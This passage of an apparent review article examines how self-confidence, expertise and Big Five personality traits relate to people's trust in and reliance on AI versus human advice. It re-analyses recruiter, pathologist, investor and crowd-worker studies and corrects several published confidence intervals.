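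Comparing accuracy also can't show whether doctors' beliefs about AI lag behind its performance. To find out, researchers would have to ask professionals how often a particular system is right and compare the answers with its record. The closest evidence comes from recruitment, where most of the recruiters surveyed expected AI-led interviews to be of lower quality than human ones, but the AI-led interviews produced more job offers. The slow rise in acceptance that Li and colleagues found is also consistent with a lag, but they measured willingness to use AI, not beliefs about its accuracy.

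Professionals can also make the opposite mistake of applying a headline result to whatever product they use. *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, attributes much of MAI-DxO's accuracy to the language models it runs on and reports that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A doctor whose hospital installed a diagnostic system in 2023 and never upgraded it has no reason to assume it is 83% accurate.

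## Expertise and self-confidence

Whether a professional should follow an AI system depends on her own accuracy as well as the system's. Whether she does follow it may depend more on how good she thinks she is. Studies of advice often run together four things that can come apart in the same recruiter:

- Skill is how often she picks the better applicant. Measuring it requires cases with known answers.
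- Experience is how many years she has recruited or how many applications she has read. It may add little skill if she never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done.
- Self-confidence in the task is her belief that she is good at recruiting in general.
- Confidence in a decision is how sure she is about one choice. A recruiter who thinks highly of her own judgement can still be torn between two similar CVs.

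A professional assessing applicants could in principle use her confidence in each decision to judge which recommendations to reject, because that confidence changes with the case. Her self-confidence in the task is no help with this, since it stays roughly the same from one applicant to the next.

### Lee and Moray's account

John Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1994 that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. The idea is based on four experiments that Lee (1992) describes in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, and could leave each one on or take over by hand. They rated their trust and self-confidence as they worked. Equipment faults affected their trust over several trials.

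A statistical model explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. The model used trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias, which corresponded to their general attitude to automation. These figures are very high for research on human behaviour, but models of this type also use earlier values to predict later ones, so some of the explained variation probably reflects operators continuing as before.

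Suppose a recruiter rates her trust in a screening system at 6 out of 10. She rates her own ability at 8 for judging management experience and 4 for judging programming skills. On Lee and Moray's account, she will judge the managers herself and let the system screen the programmers. The account also predicts that professionals will rely on AI less as their self-confidence grows, unless their trust in the AI rises too, and that two recruiters with the same trust in a system can use it very differently. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See therefore treat self-confidence, like workload, as an influence on behaviour that is separate from trust.

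This reasoning could also apply to human partners. *The dynamics of trust* describes two simulated process-control experiments that compared automation with human partners. For both, trust was related in the same way to how operators allocated tasks, but the relationship was weaker for human partners.

Recent research also supports the idea that trust and self-confidence have to be considered together. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), self-confidence on its own had mixed effects. Once the analysis accounted for participants' beliefs about the AI, more confident participants delegated fewer decisions to it, although those beliefs mattered more than self-confidence.

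A plant operator can switch a controller off, but a recruiter cannot undo having read a recommendation. High self-confidence might keep a recruiter from asking for advice without preventing advice she has already seen from influencing her.

### Self-confident recruiters

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux expected self-confident recruiters to trust the algorithm less. They measured self-confidence in the task with four statements, such as "I feel confident in my ability to conduct a successful recruitment". All participants were professionals who screen applications.

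More self-confident recruiters trusted both the human expert and the algorithm more, the opposite of what the researchers expected. For each extra point of self-confidence, trust was 0.214 points higher among recruiters who heard from the human expert (standard error 0.062) and 0.189 points higher among those who heard from the algorithm (standard error 0.068). The difference of 0.025 is well within chance, so the link between self-confidence and trust did not detectably differ between AI and human advice.

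This could be because some people choose high numbers on every rating scale. Self-confident recruiters might also feel able to spot bad advice and so see less risk in trusting recommendations.

Lee and Moray's account is about what people do when trust and self-confidence compete, so higher trust doesn't contradict it. On that account, if a recruiter's self-confidence rises by a full point and her trust by only 0.19, she should rely on the algorithm less, assuming the two scales are comparable. But the recruiters' self-confidence had almost no relationship with whether they followed the algorithm's wrong advice.

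### Experienced recruiters and a faulty interval

Recruiters' experience had no reliable relationship with their trust in either source. Surprisingly, though, more experienced recruiters seemed more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux calculated expertise by multiplying a person's years of recruiting by the number of applications they usually screen each time, then taking the logarithm. This does not measure skill. Someone with ten years' experience who screens 5 applications at a time gets the same score as someone with one year who screens 50.

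The coefficient for expertise was 0.361 with a standard error of 0.187. It comes from a logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds, so it has to be converted into an odds ratio:

Odds ratio = e^0.361 = 1.43

Each extra point of expertise thus went with odds of following the wrong advice that were 1.43 times as high. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no relationship. The 95% interval has to be calculated on the logarithmic scale first and converted afterwards:

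Lower end = e^(0.361 − 1.96 × 0.187) = 0.99

Upper end = e^(0.361 + 1.96 × 0.187) = 2.07

The published interval, 1.07 to 1.80, excludes 1. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.187 directly from the odds ratio gives these limits, but 0.187 is a standard error on the log-odds scale. The correct interval includes 1, consistent with the p-value of 0.053 that the researchers report in their discussion. Every row of their table has the same mistake.

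| Characteristic | Odds ratio for following wrong advice | Published interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 1.43 | 1.07 to 1.80 | 0.99 to 2.07 |
| Self-confidence in recruiting | 1.06 | 0.75 to 1.37 | 0.78 to 1.45 |
| Rating oneself above the system | 1.38 | 1.14 to 1.62 | 1.09 to 1.75 |
| Trust in one's own evaluation | 0.72 | 0.38 to 1.06 | 0.51 to 1.01 |

A p-value of 0.053 is hardly different from 0.049, so the correction alone doesn't make the finding worthless. The sample is a more serious problem. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux write that the analysis covered the 156 recruiters who received wrong advice from the algorithm, but their table lists 287 observations, which is everyone who received the algorithm's advice, right or wrong.

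The published fit statistics show that the larger number, 287, is correct. A logistic regression on 156 people could not have a log-likelihood as low as the reported −159.7, because giving everyone a 50% chance would produce about −108. With 287 recruiters, of whom 82 followed wrong advice, the standard formula gives the published pseudo-R² of 0.115.

The analysis counts the 139 recruiters who got correct advice as having resisted wrong advice, although they never saw any. Random assignment should have made the two groups similarly experienced, so this mostly adds noise and makes any real relationship between expertise and resisting wrong advice look weaker. But a chance difference in experience between the groups could also produce a relationship that isn't real.

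Even a reliable coefficient would not show that experienced recruiters defer to algorithms, because the study did not record recruiters' judgements before they saw the advice. If experienced recruiters happened to prefer the weaker CV, they would have agreed with the wrong advice without being influenced by it.

The researchers again point to recruiters' unfamiliarity with opaque systems. Consistent with this, recruiters who had used such systems at work rated the algorithm's advice 0.27 points lower than those who had not, a barely significant difference. Familiarity with the tool may matter more than job expertise, but lower trust among users isn't evidence that they reject more wrong advice.

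### Recruiters who rated themselves above the system

The recruiters who rated their own judgement above the algorithm's were more likely to have followed its wrong advice, and the corrected interval for this association still excludes 1. This finding seems to directly contradict Lee and Moray's account, and Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux interpret it as overconfidence.

The mix of right and wrong advice matters more here because recruiters made this comparison after seeing the recommendation. Wrong advice may have led some of them to think less of the system and rate themselves above it. Such ratings would then be more common among recruiters who received wrong advice, the only ones who could follow it. The analysis would therefore show a relationship even if the ratings were unrelated to the choices within that group. This may not be the whole explanation, since wrong advice barely lowered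 trust in the algorithm.

Alternatively, these recruiters may have preferred the weaker applicant from the start. A recruiter who thinks she is better than the system, but happens to agree with its recommendation this time, has made a mistake without deferring to anyone.

The study's closest measure of confidence in a particular decision is trust in one's own evaluation. Recruiters who trusted their own evaluation more tended to follow wrong advice less, as Lee and Moray would predict, but the corrected interval narrowly includes no effect.

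### Pathologists

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) separates experience from confidence more clearly. Of its 28 professional participants, 25 were pathologists and more than half had over 15 years' experience. The participants first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images on their own. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with estimates from a working AI system.

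For each image, the researchers scored reliance on the AI from 0 (no change from the first estimate) to 1 (full adoption of the AI's estimate). The average was 0.51.

| Characteristic | Change in reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One step up in experience (four bands, from under 5 to over 15 years) | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
| One more point of confidence in the estimate made alone (five-point scale) | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
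| One more point of confidence in the estimate made with AI | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

Pathologists in the top band scored about 0.18 lower than those in the bottom band, although the latter included only two people. This is the opposite of the recruiters' result, and the evidence for it is somewhat better.

However, a flaw in the score could produce the same pattern. The score counts any change between the two sessions as reliance, even a change away from the advice. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's estimate is 50%, and two weeks later she enters 30%. Her score is 10 / (20 + 10) = 0.33, although she moved away from the AI's estimate. Experienced pathologists may score lower simply because their estimates are more consistent from one session to the next.

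Rosbach and colleagues measure self-efficacy, which is close to self-confidence in the task, by participants' confidence in the estimates they made alone. But participants rated this confidence separately for every image, so the measure at least partly reflects confidence in individual decisions. It is weakly related to reliance.

Confidence in the estimate made with AI had a stronger relationship, in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that feeling confident may increase dependence on the system. But participants rated their confidence when they submitted the final estimate, so agreeing with the system could just as well have made them more confident.

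Less reliance on the AI was not clearly better or worse, since a pathologist who ignored it would have avoided some serious mistakes but made less accurate estimates overall. In practice, pathologists often need to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Judged by that threshold, they abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice and corrected 29 errors after right advice. However, using the AI reduced their average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

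### Experiments with the public

The clearest evidence that self-confidence lowers reliance comes from non-professionals. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds. In the real rounds, most participants received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the advisor either had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

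Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, while those who got every round right did so 18% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, though they did not ask participants how confident they felt.

Practice scores were mostly luck, since the average was 2.65 out of 5 and guessing would give 2.5. That arguably makes them more useful as a stand-in for self-confidence. Participants saw their results, so those who guessed well had reason to feel confident without being much better at the task. If so, lucky guesses in practice were part of the reason people ignored advice.

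The one exception was the well-trained human analyst, whose advice participants followed about 24% of the time regardless of their practice scores. Participants with perfect practice scores switched to a well-tested algorithm's answer about 20% of the time, so they slightly favoured the human. Across all conditions, though, each correct practice answer reduced switching by similar amounts, 1.1 percentage points with AI advice and 0.8 with human advice. As with the recruiters, self-confidence had little effect on whether participants favoured AI or human advice.

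These switching rates combine right and wrong advice. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. In the study, 121 British crowd workers read short summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over three days. They answered on a slider from −100 (fall) to 100 (rise), saw an AI prediction, and answered again. The study measured confidence in each decision as the first answer's distance from zero.

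When the AI disagreed with them, participants accepted its prediction 23.2% of the time if their first answer was more confident than the median and 42.3% if it was less confident. In this report's terms, the results were:

| First answer | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confident | 27.9% | 79.1% | 1.07 |
| Less confident | 41.2% | 56.8% | 0.98 |

Random switching would give a sum of 1. Confident participants rejected far more wrong advice, but mainly because they rejected more advice overall. Neither group was very good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, which is understandable because it is hard to predict a share price from about 50 words.

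Confident participants paid more attention to the AI's stated accuracy, which the researchers set at random. They accepted 16.0% of its predictions when the stated accuracy was 51% and 29.8% when it was 80%. Less confident participants accepted 39.8% and 44.9% respectively, but this difference was not reliable.

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that "shaping" people's confidence could improve the performance of humans and AI together by nearly 50%. The study doesn't support this. The figure is the relative difference in how often people accepted right advice (27.9% versus 41.2%), not a gain in accuracy. Achieving even that would mean lowering people's confidence whenever the AI was right and raising it whenever the AI was wrong, and anyone who knew when the AI was right could just give people the answer.

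The researchers also measured confidence without manipulating it, so hard questions may have made people both less confident and more willing to take advice. The slider contributes to the link between confidence and taking advice, because someone who starts at 90 has to move much further to change sides than someone who starts at 5.

### Experienced investors

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested a current language model with 240 American retail investors recruited online. The participants invest their own money and are not investment professionals. They ranked three pharmaceutical shares, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and then ranked the shares again.

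The 88 participants who called themselves advanced or expert investors moved less towards the chatbot's ranking than the 152 who called themselves beginners or intermediates (an average of 0.96 compared with 1.40, where 4 is the largest possible move). They also changed their ranking less often (39% compared with 52%). Neither difference remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

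Their opinions of the chatbot showed the opposite pattern. The more experienced group rated its moral trustworthiness, meaning how ethical and sincere it seemed, at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.75 in the less experienced group. This difference does remain significant after correction. The more experienced group also felt less influenced (4.29 compared with 5.14).

Stated trust and reliance also diverge here, but in an unusual direction, as higher trust ratings go with slightly less reliance. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because under Lee and Moray's account an investor can believe that an adviser is honest and still prefer her own analysis.

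The result is limited as evidence about expertise because participants rated their own experience, so the more experienced group may partly consist of people who think highly of themselves. The three shares also had no correct order, so it is impossible to tell whether moving less was wise. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether experienced investors resist AI in particular or advice in general.

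After the conversation, the less experienced investors' confidence in their rankings rose by 8.8 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 for the others. The chatbot had argued for its assigned ranking regardless of whether that ranking was good. This is a reason to be careful with confidence ratings given after advice, such as the pathologists', since the advice may have produced the confidence.

### When confidence protects and when it blocks

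When confidence makes people reject more advice of every kind, they make fewer mistakes with a poor system but more with a good one. The table uses the crowd workers' acceptance rates to illustrate when rejecting more advice helps. It shows how often each group would reach the right answer after disagreeing with the AI if acceptance rates stayed the same.

| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | More confident | Less confident |
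|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.5% | 49.0% |
| 63% | 47% | 47% |
| 80% | 38.1% | 44.3% |

Self-confidence helps below about 63% and hurts above it. That threshold applies only to this experiment, but the general point doesn't depend on it. For example, the generalists in Microsoft's diagnostic study would lose accuracy by trusting their own judgement over the system's. The national security professionals who discounted an algorithm's forecasts also lost accuracy, although nobody measured whether self-confidence was the reason.

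Confidence in a decision can be a better guide than this, provided it is higher when the person is right. Suppose a doctor feels sure about half of her cases and is right in 90% of those but only 60% of the rest, while an AI system is right in 80% of each group. If she keeps her own answer when she feels sure and takes the system's when she doesn't, she will be right 85% of the time, compared with 75% on her own and 80% if she always takes the system's answer.

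Now suppose a second doctor is right in 75% of cases whether or not she feels sure. The same policy would make her right in 77.5% of cases, and she would do better to follow the system every time. The two doctors have the same skill, and could have the same years of experience and the same faith in their own ability. They differ in how closely their confidence tracks their accuracy, which none of these studies of recruiters, pathologists or investors reports.

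## Extraversion, neuroticism and the other broad personality traits

A recruiter can be confident judging managers and unsure judging programmers, but her broad personality traits should stay much the same whatever she is working on. If these traits shaped how people respond to AI advice, an employer could use a short questionnaire to predict who will follow a new system too readily and who will ignore it.

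Most research on this question uses the Big Five, a set of traits that psychologists derived from the words people use to describe personality. Each trait is a scale, so people score higher or lower on extraversion instead of being either extraverts or introverts.

| Trait | People with high scores tend to be | Why it might affect responses to AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociable, assertive, cheerful | They trust other people more readily and may extend this to machines |
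| Neuroticism | Anxious, moody, easily stressed | They may worry that the advice is wrong |
| Agreeableness | Warm, helpful, cooperative | A readiness to trust others is part of the trait |
| Conscientiousness | Organised, careful, reliable | They may check advice more thoroughly, or value a tool that promises accuracy |
| Openness | Curious, imaginative | They may enjoy new technology, or prefer to solve the problem themselves |

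Several of these reasons apply just as well to advice from a person. An anxious recruiter may worry about following anyone's recommendation. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* describes a study by Kraus and colleagues in which more extraverted people trusted other people more, and people who trusted others more also trusted automated driving more. If extraversion works this way, it should also raise trust in a human expert and leave the source effect unchanged. Conscientiousness and openness could plausibly have effects in either direction, so researchers can explain almost any result afterwards.

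Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux predicted that extraverted, agreeable and conscientious recruiters would have a greater propensity to trust algorithms, and that neurotic recruiters would have a lower one. Extraversion and agreeableness were weakly correlated with this propensity, as predicted, but the predictions for conscientiousness and neuroticism failed. Because the propensity is a general outlook, these results don't show whether the traits affected recruiters' trust in the recommendation they received, or their choice of applicant.

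### Two questions per trait

The recruiters' personality questionnaire had only 10 statements, two for each trait. One was "I see myself as someone who is relaxed, handles stress well", and agreeing with it lowers a person's neuroticism score. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of AI assistants, used a similar questionnaire, which included the statement "I see myself as someone who is reserved". Longer versions have 30 or 44 statements, but busy professionals are less likely to finish them.

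The usual check on a questionnaire is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions about the same thing. It is near 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they agree perfectly. The recruiters' trait scores had an average alpha of 0.57, compared with 0.91 for the four statements about self-confidence in recruiting. For a scale with two equally variable questions, alpha depends only on the correlation r between them:

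Alpha = 2r / (1 + r)

An alpha of 0.57 means a correlation of about 0.40 between the two questions about a trait, so a recruiter's answer to one only moderately predicted her answer to the other. This is partly deliberate, because two nearly identical questions would correlate more strongly but cover less of the trait. Alpha therefore probably understates the questionnaire's quality somewhat.

Imprecise measurement makes real relationships look weaker. If we treat alpha as the reliability of the trait score and assume that the other variable is measured perfectly, then:

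Observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A true correlation of 0.28 would appear as 0.28 × √0.57 = 0.21, and one of 0.20 would appear as 0.15. The recruiter study may therefore understate how much the traits matter, and its null results are weaker evidence than they would be with a longer questionnaire.

### Trust in the algorithm's advice

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux correlated four of the traits with trust in the algorithm's recommendation, separately for right and wrong advice. The last column, which is not in their paper, tests whether the two correlations differ.

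| Trait | Correlation with trust, right advice (139 recruiters) | Correlation with trust, wrong advice (148 recruiters) | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Neuroticism | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

Two of the eight correlations were statistically reliable. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, recruiters who scored higher on extraversion tended to trust it more, and those who scored higher on neuroticism tended to trust it less.

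Both relationships are weak. On its own, extraversion explains 4.4% of the variance in trust, and neuroticism explains 3.6% (the squares of their correlations with trust). If we split recruiters into a more extraverted half and a less extraverted half, and scores follow a bell curve, about 57% of the more extraverted half would report above-average trust, compared with 43% of the other half. Correcting for the short questionnaire raises the variance explained to about 8% for extraversion and 6% for neuroticism, which is still modest.

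One or both of these correlations may be due to chance. If none of the traits mattered and the eight tests were independent, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.006, and neither correlation meets it. They are still some evidence, though, because both are in the direction that Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux expected from earlier research on trust.

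Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that extraverts' positive emotions may make persuasive but incorrect information more credible to them, and that neurotic people make decisions more cautiously. These explanations are about wrong advice in particular, so they need the correlations to differ between wrong and right advice. It isn't enough that one correlation is significant and the other is not. The standard test converts each correlation with a function called atanh, which makes its sampling error predictable, and divides the difference by its standard error:

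z = (atanh r₁ − atanh r₂) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

The test statistic for extraversion is (0.213 − 0.121) / 0.119, or about 0.8. For neuroticism, it is about 1.9 in absolute value. A value of 1.96 or more would count as significant. (The results are the same with the paper's other figure of 156 recruiters with wrong advice, which would leave 131 with right advice.) There is no good evidence that extraversion matters more when the advice is wrong. The result for neuroticism falls just short of significance and might justify another experiment.

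It would also be surprising if neurotic recruiters had distrusted only the wrong advice, because recruiters in general barely distinguished right advice from wrong. If the neurotic recruiters had read the CVs more closely and noticed the mistake, they should also have been less likely to follow the wrong advice, but they were not.

The researchers also ran two regressions, one for each source, on all recruiters who had received advice. Each estimates how trust changes with one trait while holding constant the other traits and characteristics such as age, gender and experience. The table shows the change in trust, on a 9-point scale, for each extra point on a trait, with standard errors in brackets.

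| Trait | Trust in the algorithm's advice | Trust in the expert's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.059 (0.050) | 0.025 (0.050) |
| Neuroticism | 0.040 (0.053) | 0.004 (0.052) |
| Agreeableness | 0.052 (0.062) | 0.089 (0.061) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.008 (0.068) | 0.222 (0.063) |
| Openness | 0.012 (0.053) | 0.043 (0.049) |

No trait reliably predicted trust in the algorithm. The strongest trait result in the study was that more conscientious recruiters trusted the human expert more.

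The regression for the algorithm also controlled for the propensity to trust algorithms. If extraverted recruiters trust a recommendation because they trust algorithms in general, the regression removes that effect. The result shows only that extraversion added little beyond this propensity, so extraversion may still be related to trust.

### Following the algorithm's errors

Recruiters' choices are a better test of reliance. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux analysed which recruiters followed the algorithm's advice and ranked the less suitable applicant first. An odds ratio below 1 means that recruiters who scored higher on a trait were less likely to do this. The intervals given here correct a calculation error in the published intervals, including the one for expertise.

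| Trait | Odds ratio for following wrong advice | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.97 | 0.78 to 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 1.03 | 0.82 to 1.30 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.73 to 1.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
| Openness | 0.99 | 0.79 to 1.25 |

Extraversion and neuroticism, the two traits that were associated with trust in the incorrect advice, had no detectable relationship with following it. The estimates are almost exactly 1, although the intervals are wide enough to allow for moderate effects.

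This analysis held trust in the recommendation constant, so a trait could still have affected choices by changing trust. However, a trait that shifted trust slightly would probably have changed few decisions, because trust itself had no reliable relationship with following the wrong advice (odds ratio 1.31, corrected interval 0.95 to 1.80).

Conscientiousness is the exception, with each extra point associated with 28% lower odds of following the wrong advice. The published interval for the odds ratio, 0.44 to 1.01, just includes no effect, but the corrected interval excludes it. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that conscientious people decide carefully and consider themselves competent, so the algorithm influences them less.

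This explanation may be right, but the analysis has the same weaknesses as the results on expertise. In particular, nobody recorded recruiters' judgements before they saw the recommendation. Conscientious recruiters may have read the CVs more carefully and preferred the better applicant from the start, which would mean they were better at the task rather than more resistant to algorithms. *Personalized to Persuade* avoids this problem by asking participants for a decision before and after they talk to an AI assistant.

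Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux have made their raw data public, so other researchers could check whether conscientious recruiters in the control group also chose the better applicant more often. If they did, the trait's effect probably has little to do with AI.

These results do not match the paper's abstract, where Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux write that extraversion, neuroticism and self-confidence "are associated with a differential use of algorithmic recommendations". Extraversion and neuroticism were associated with how recruiters rated wrong advice, not with whether they used it. The abstract's list also omits conscientiousness, the only Big Five trait associated with recruiters' choices. The researchers are more accurate in the discussion section, where they report that personality traits had no significant impact on trust, except that conscientious recruiters trusted the human expert more.

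### Testing whether a trait matters more for AI advice

The word "differential" could also mean that personality affects responses to AI advice differently from responses to human advice. A correlation between a trait and trust in AI cannot establish this. Suppose recruiters gave these average trust ratings:

| Recruiters | Trust in the algorithm | Trust in the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Less extraverted | 6.3 | 6.8 |
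| More extraverted | 6.8 | 7.3 |

In this invented example, extraversion goes with half a point more trust in the algorithm. But both groups prefer the expert by half a point, so knowing how extraverted a recruiter is would not help to predict how much she prefers human advice. For that, the gap between the sources would have to be larger in one group than in the other. Statisticians call this a trait-by-source interaction, and they test it by analysing both sources together:

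Trust = a + b × trait + c × source + d × (trait × source)

Here "source" is 0 for the expert and 1 for the algorithm. The number b is the trait's effect on trust in the expert, and d is how much that effect changes when the advice comes from the algorithm. A claim that a trait matters differently for AI needs evidence that d is not zero.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux ran a separate regression for each source and did not report a test of whether the effects of personality differed between sources, but their published figures allow a rough one. The effect of extraversion on trust was 0.034 points larger with the algorithm than with the expert (standard error 0.071). For neuroticism, the difference was 0.036 (standard error 0.074). There is no sign of an interaction for either trait.

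The effect of conscientiousness on trust was 0.214 points smaller for the algorithm than for the human expert (SE = 0.093, p = 0.02). The expert's advantage in trust may therefore have been greater among more conscientious recruiters, perhaps because they valued the expert's history with the company, which the algorithm lacked. However, the two effects are not quite comparable, because only the algorithm's regression controlled for a general propensity to trust the source. The p-value is also above 0.01, which would be an appropriate threshold for testing five traits.

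The researchers also did not report how the traits correlated with trust in the expert's wrong advice, so extraverted recruiters may have been just as trusting when the human was wrong.

An experiment needs to be large to detect such interactions. Suppose that a trait's correlation with trust is 0.20 for AI advice and zero for human advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 385 people in each group:

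n = 3 + 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh 0.20)² ≈ 385

If the true correlation is 0.20 and the questionnaire is as imprecise as the recruiters' was, the observed correlation would be only 0.15, and the number needed would rise to about 680 per group. The regressions covered 287 recruiters who received the algorithm's advice and 270 who received the expert's, so they had roughly a two in three chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 in the observed correlations. For comparing right and wrong advice from the algorithm alone, the chance was about 40%. The study therefore can't rule out modest interactions.

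### A card game with random advice

Another experiment measured traits more thoroughly and compared AI with human advice, but its measure of reliance has a serious problem. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, recruited 171 volunteers, mostly women and on average 23 years old. In each of ten rounds, participants saw four numbered cards and guessed whether a fifth would be higher or lower than the fourth. Two groups also saw an arrow suggesting an answer. The researchers told one group that the suggestions came from earlier participants and the other that they came from an AI algorithm. A third group received no suggestions. Everyone completed a 44-statement Big Five questionnaire.

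Neither extraversion nor neuroticism reliably predicted how often players agreed with the suggestions. The standardised coefficients, which resemble correlations, were −0.07 (p = 0.49) and −0.12 (p = 0.28). These are too weak and uncertain to show that extraverted or neurotic players followed the advice less.

The evidence on stated trust is not much stronger. Neuroticism did not reliably predict trust ratings when the analysis included only the Big Five (−0.16, p = 0.16). It did so only after Sharan and Romano added locus of control, the extent to which people feel in control of events in their lives (−0.25, p = 0.03). Neither regression was significant as a whole. They nevertheless report in their abstract that neuroticism predicted lower trust, and they speculate that neurotic people feel less trust without acting on it.

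This would match the recruiters' results, but the experiment was very unlikely to find anything else. The suggestions were random, so a player who ignored them would agree with about 5 out of 10. Players agreed with an average of 5.0 when they thought the suggestions came from AI and 4.6 when they thought they came from people. The standard deviation between players was 1.36, smaller than the 1.58 expected from coin tosses. There is little sign that anyone followed the advice, and the differences between players were mostly noise, which a personality questionnaire can't predict.

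The experiment also doesn't show that any trait affects responses to AI and human advice differently. The main regressions combined both advice groups. Sharan and Romano looked at the groups separately for openness and reported that it predicted response times with human suggestions but not AI ones. However, the p-value for human suggestions was 0.08, and they did not test whether the relationship between openness and response times differed between the groups.

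### Trust in other people

The recruiters' pattern appears more clearly in research on trust between people. *Polymorphism of the Oxytocin Receptor Gene Modulates Behavioral and Attitudinal Trust* reports how the Big Five traits correlated with people's attitudes about trust and their trusting behaviour.

| Trait | Trusting attitudes, women | Trusting attitudes, men | Trusting behaviour, women | Trusting behaviour, men |
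|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Neuroticism | −0.15 | −0.22 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.19 |

The correlations of extraversion and neuroticism with trusting attitudes were close to those for recruiters who received wrong advice from the algorithm. Again, neither trait was strongly related to behaviour. The only reliable correlation with behaviour was that more conscientious men trusted less.

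One explanation is that attitudes and personality are both measured by self-report. A cheerful person may describe both herself and other people favourably, which would produce a correlation between the two questionnaires without necessarily affecting what she does. If the same happens with attitudes to AI, questionnaire studies will overstate how much personality affects decisions.

### What the published findings add up to

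Summaries of the research tend to conclude that extraversion raises trust in AI systems and neuroticism lowers it, and there is some evidence for this. Of 58 papers published between 2008 and 2021 on personality and trust in AI systems (mostly robots, self-driving vehicles and chatbots), five reported more trust among extraverted people and one reported less. Three reported less trust among neurotic people, and none highlighted more.

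About 23 of the 58 papers examined extraversion and 21 examined neuroticism, but most of them did not highlight a simple relationship between either trait and trust. Three did for neuroticism, and in one of these, by Sharan and Romano, the result depended on including locus of control. Positive results were more common for agreeableness (nine of about 20 papers) and openness (eight of about 19).

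A non-significant result doesn't prove that a trait has no effect, because small studies often miss weak effects. But researchers are more likely to publish and emphasise significant results, so the true share of positive findings may be lower than the published share.

Research on automated driving illustrates how inconsistent the findings are. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* contrasts a study by Kraus and colleagues, which linked extraversion indirectly to more trust, with one by Li and colleagues, in which more extraverted people reported less trust in a questionnaire. Li and colleagues found no effect of extraversion in the driving simulator.

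The best evidence that extraversion and neuroticism matter comes from research that followed trust over time. *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2024) tracked participants' trust as they used an automated threat detector, and identified three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", "disbelievers" and "oscillators". The groups differed on seven of the 28 personal characteristics measured, including extraversion and neuroticism, whereas chance would produce only one or two differences. Personality may therefore affect how trust changes with experience, which an experiment with a single recommendation can't detect. But the groups describe trust, not reliance, and the study had no human advisor for comparison.

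### Attitudes to AI and belief in its predictions

Many studies measure attitudes toward AI in general instead of toward a particular recommendation. A general attitude is less closely tied to decisions than stated trust is, since someone can like AI and still reject its advice about a patient. Even on general attitudes, the traits do not have consistent effects. The table compares a Japanese survey, reported in *GAAIS-J*, with *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence*.

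| Trait | Correlation with positive attitudes, Japanese survey | Attitudes of nursing students with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.09 | No relationship |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | More negative |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | More negative |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | More negative |
| Openness | 0.30 | More positive |

Agreeableness and conscientiousness were associated with positive attitudes in one study and negative attitudes in the other. The studies differed in sample, questionnaire and culture, so it is hard to know why their results conflict. The results for neuroticism and openness were more consistent.

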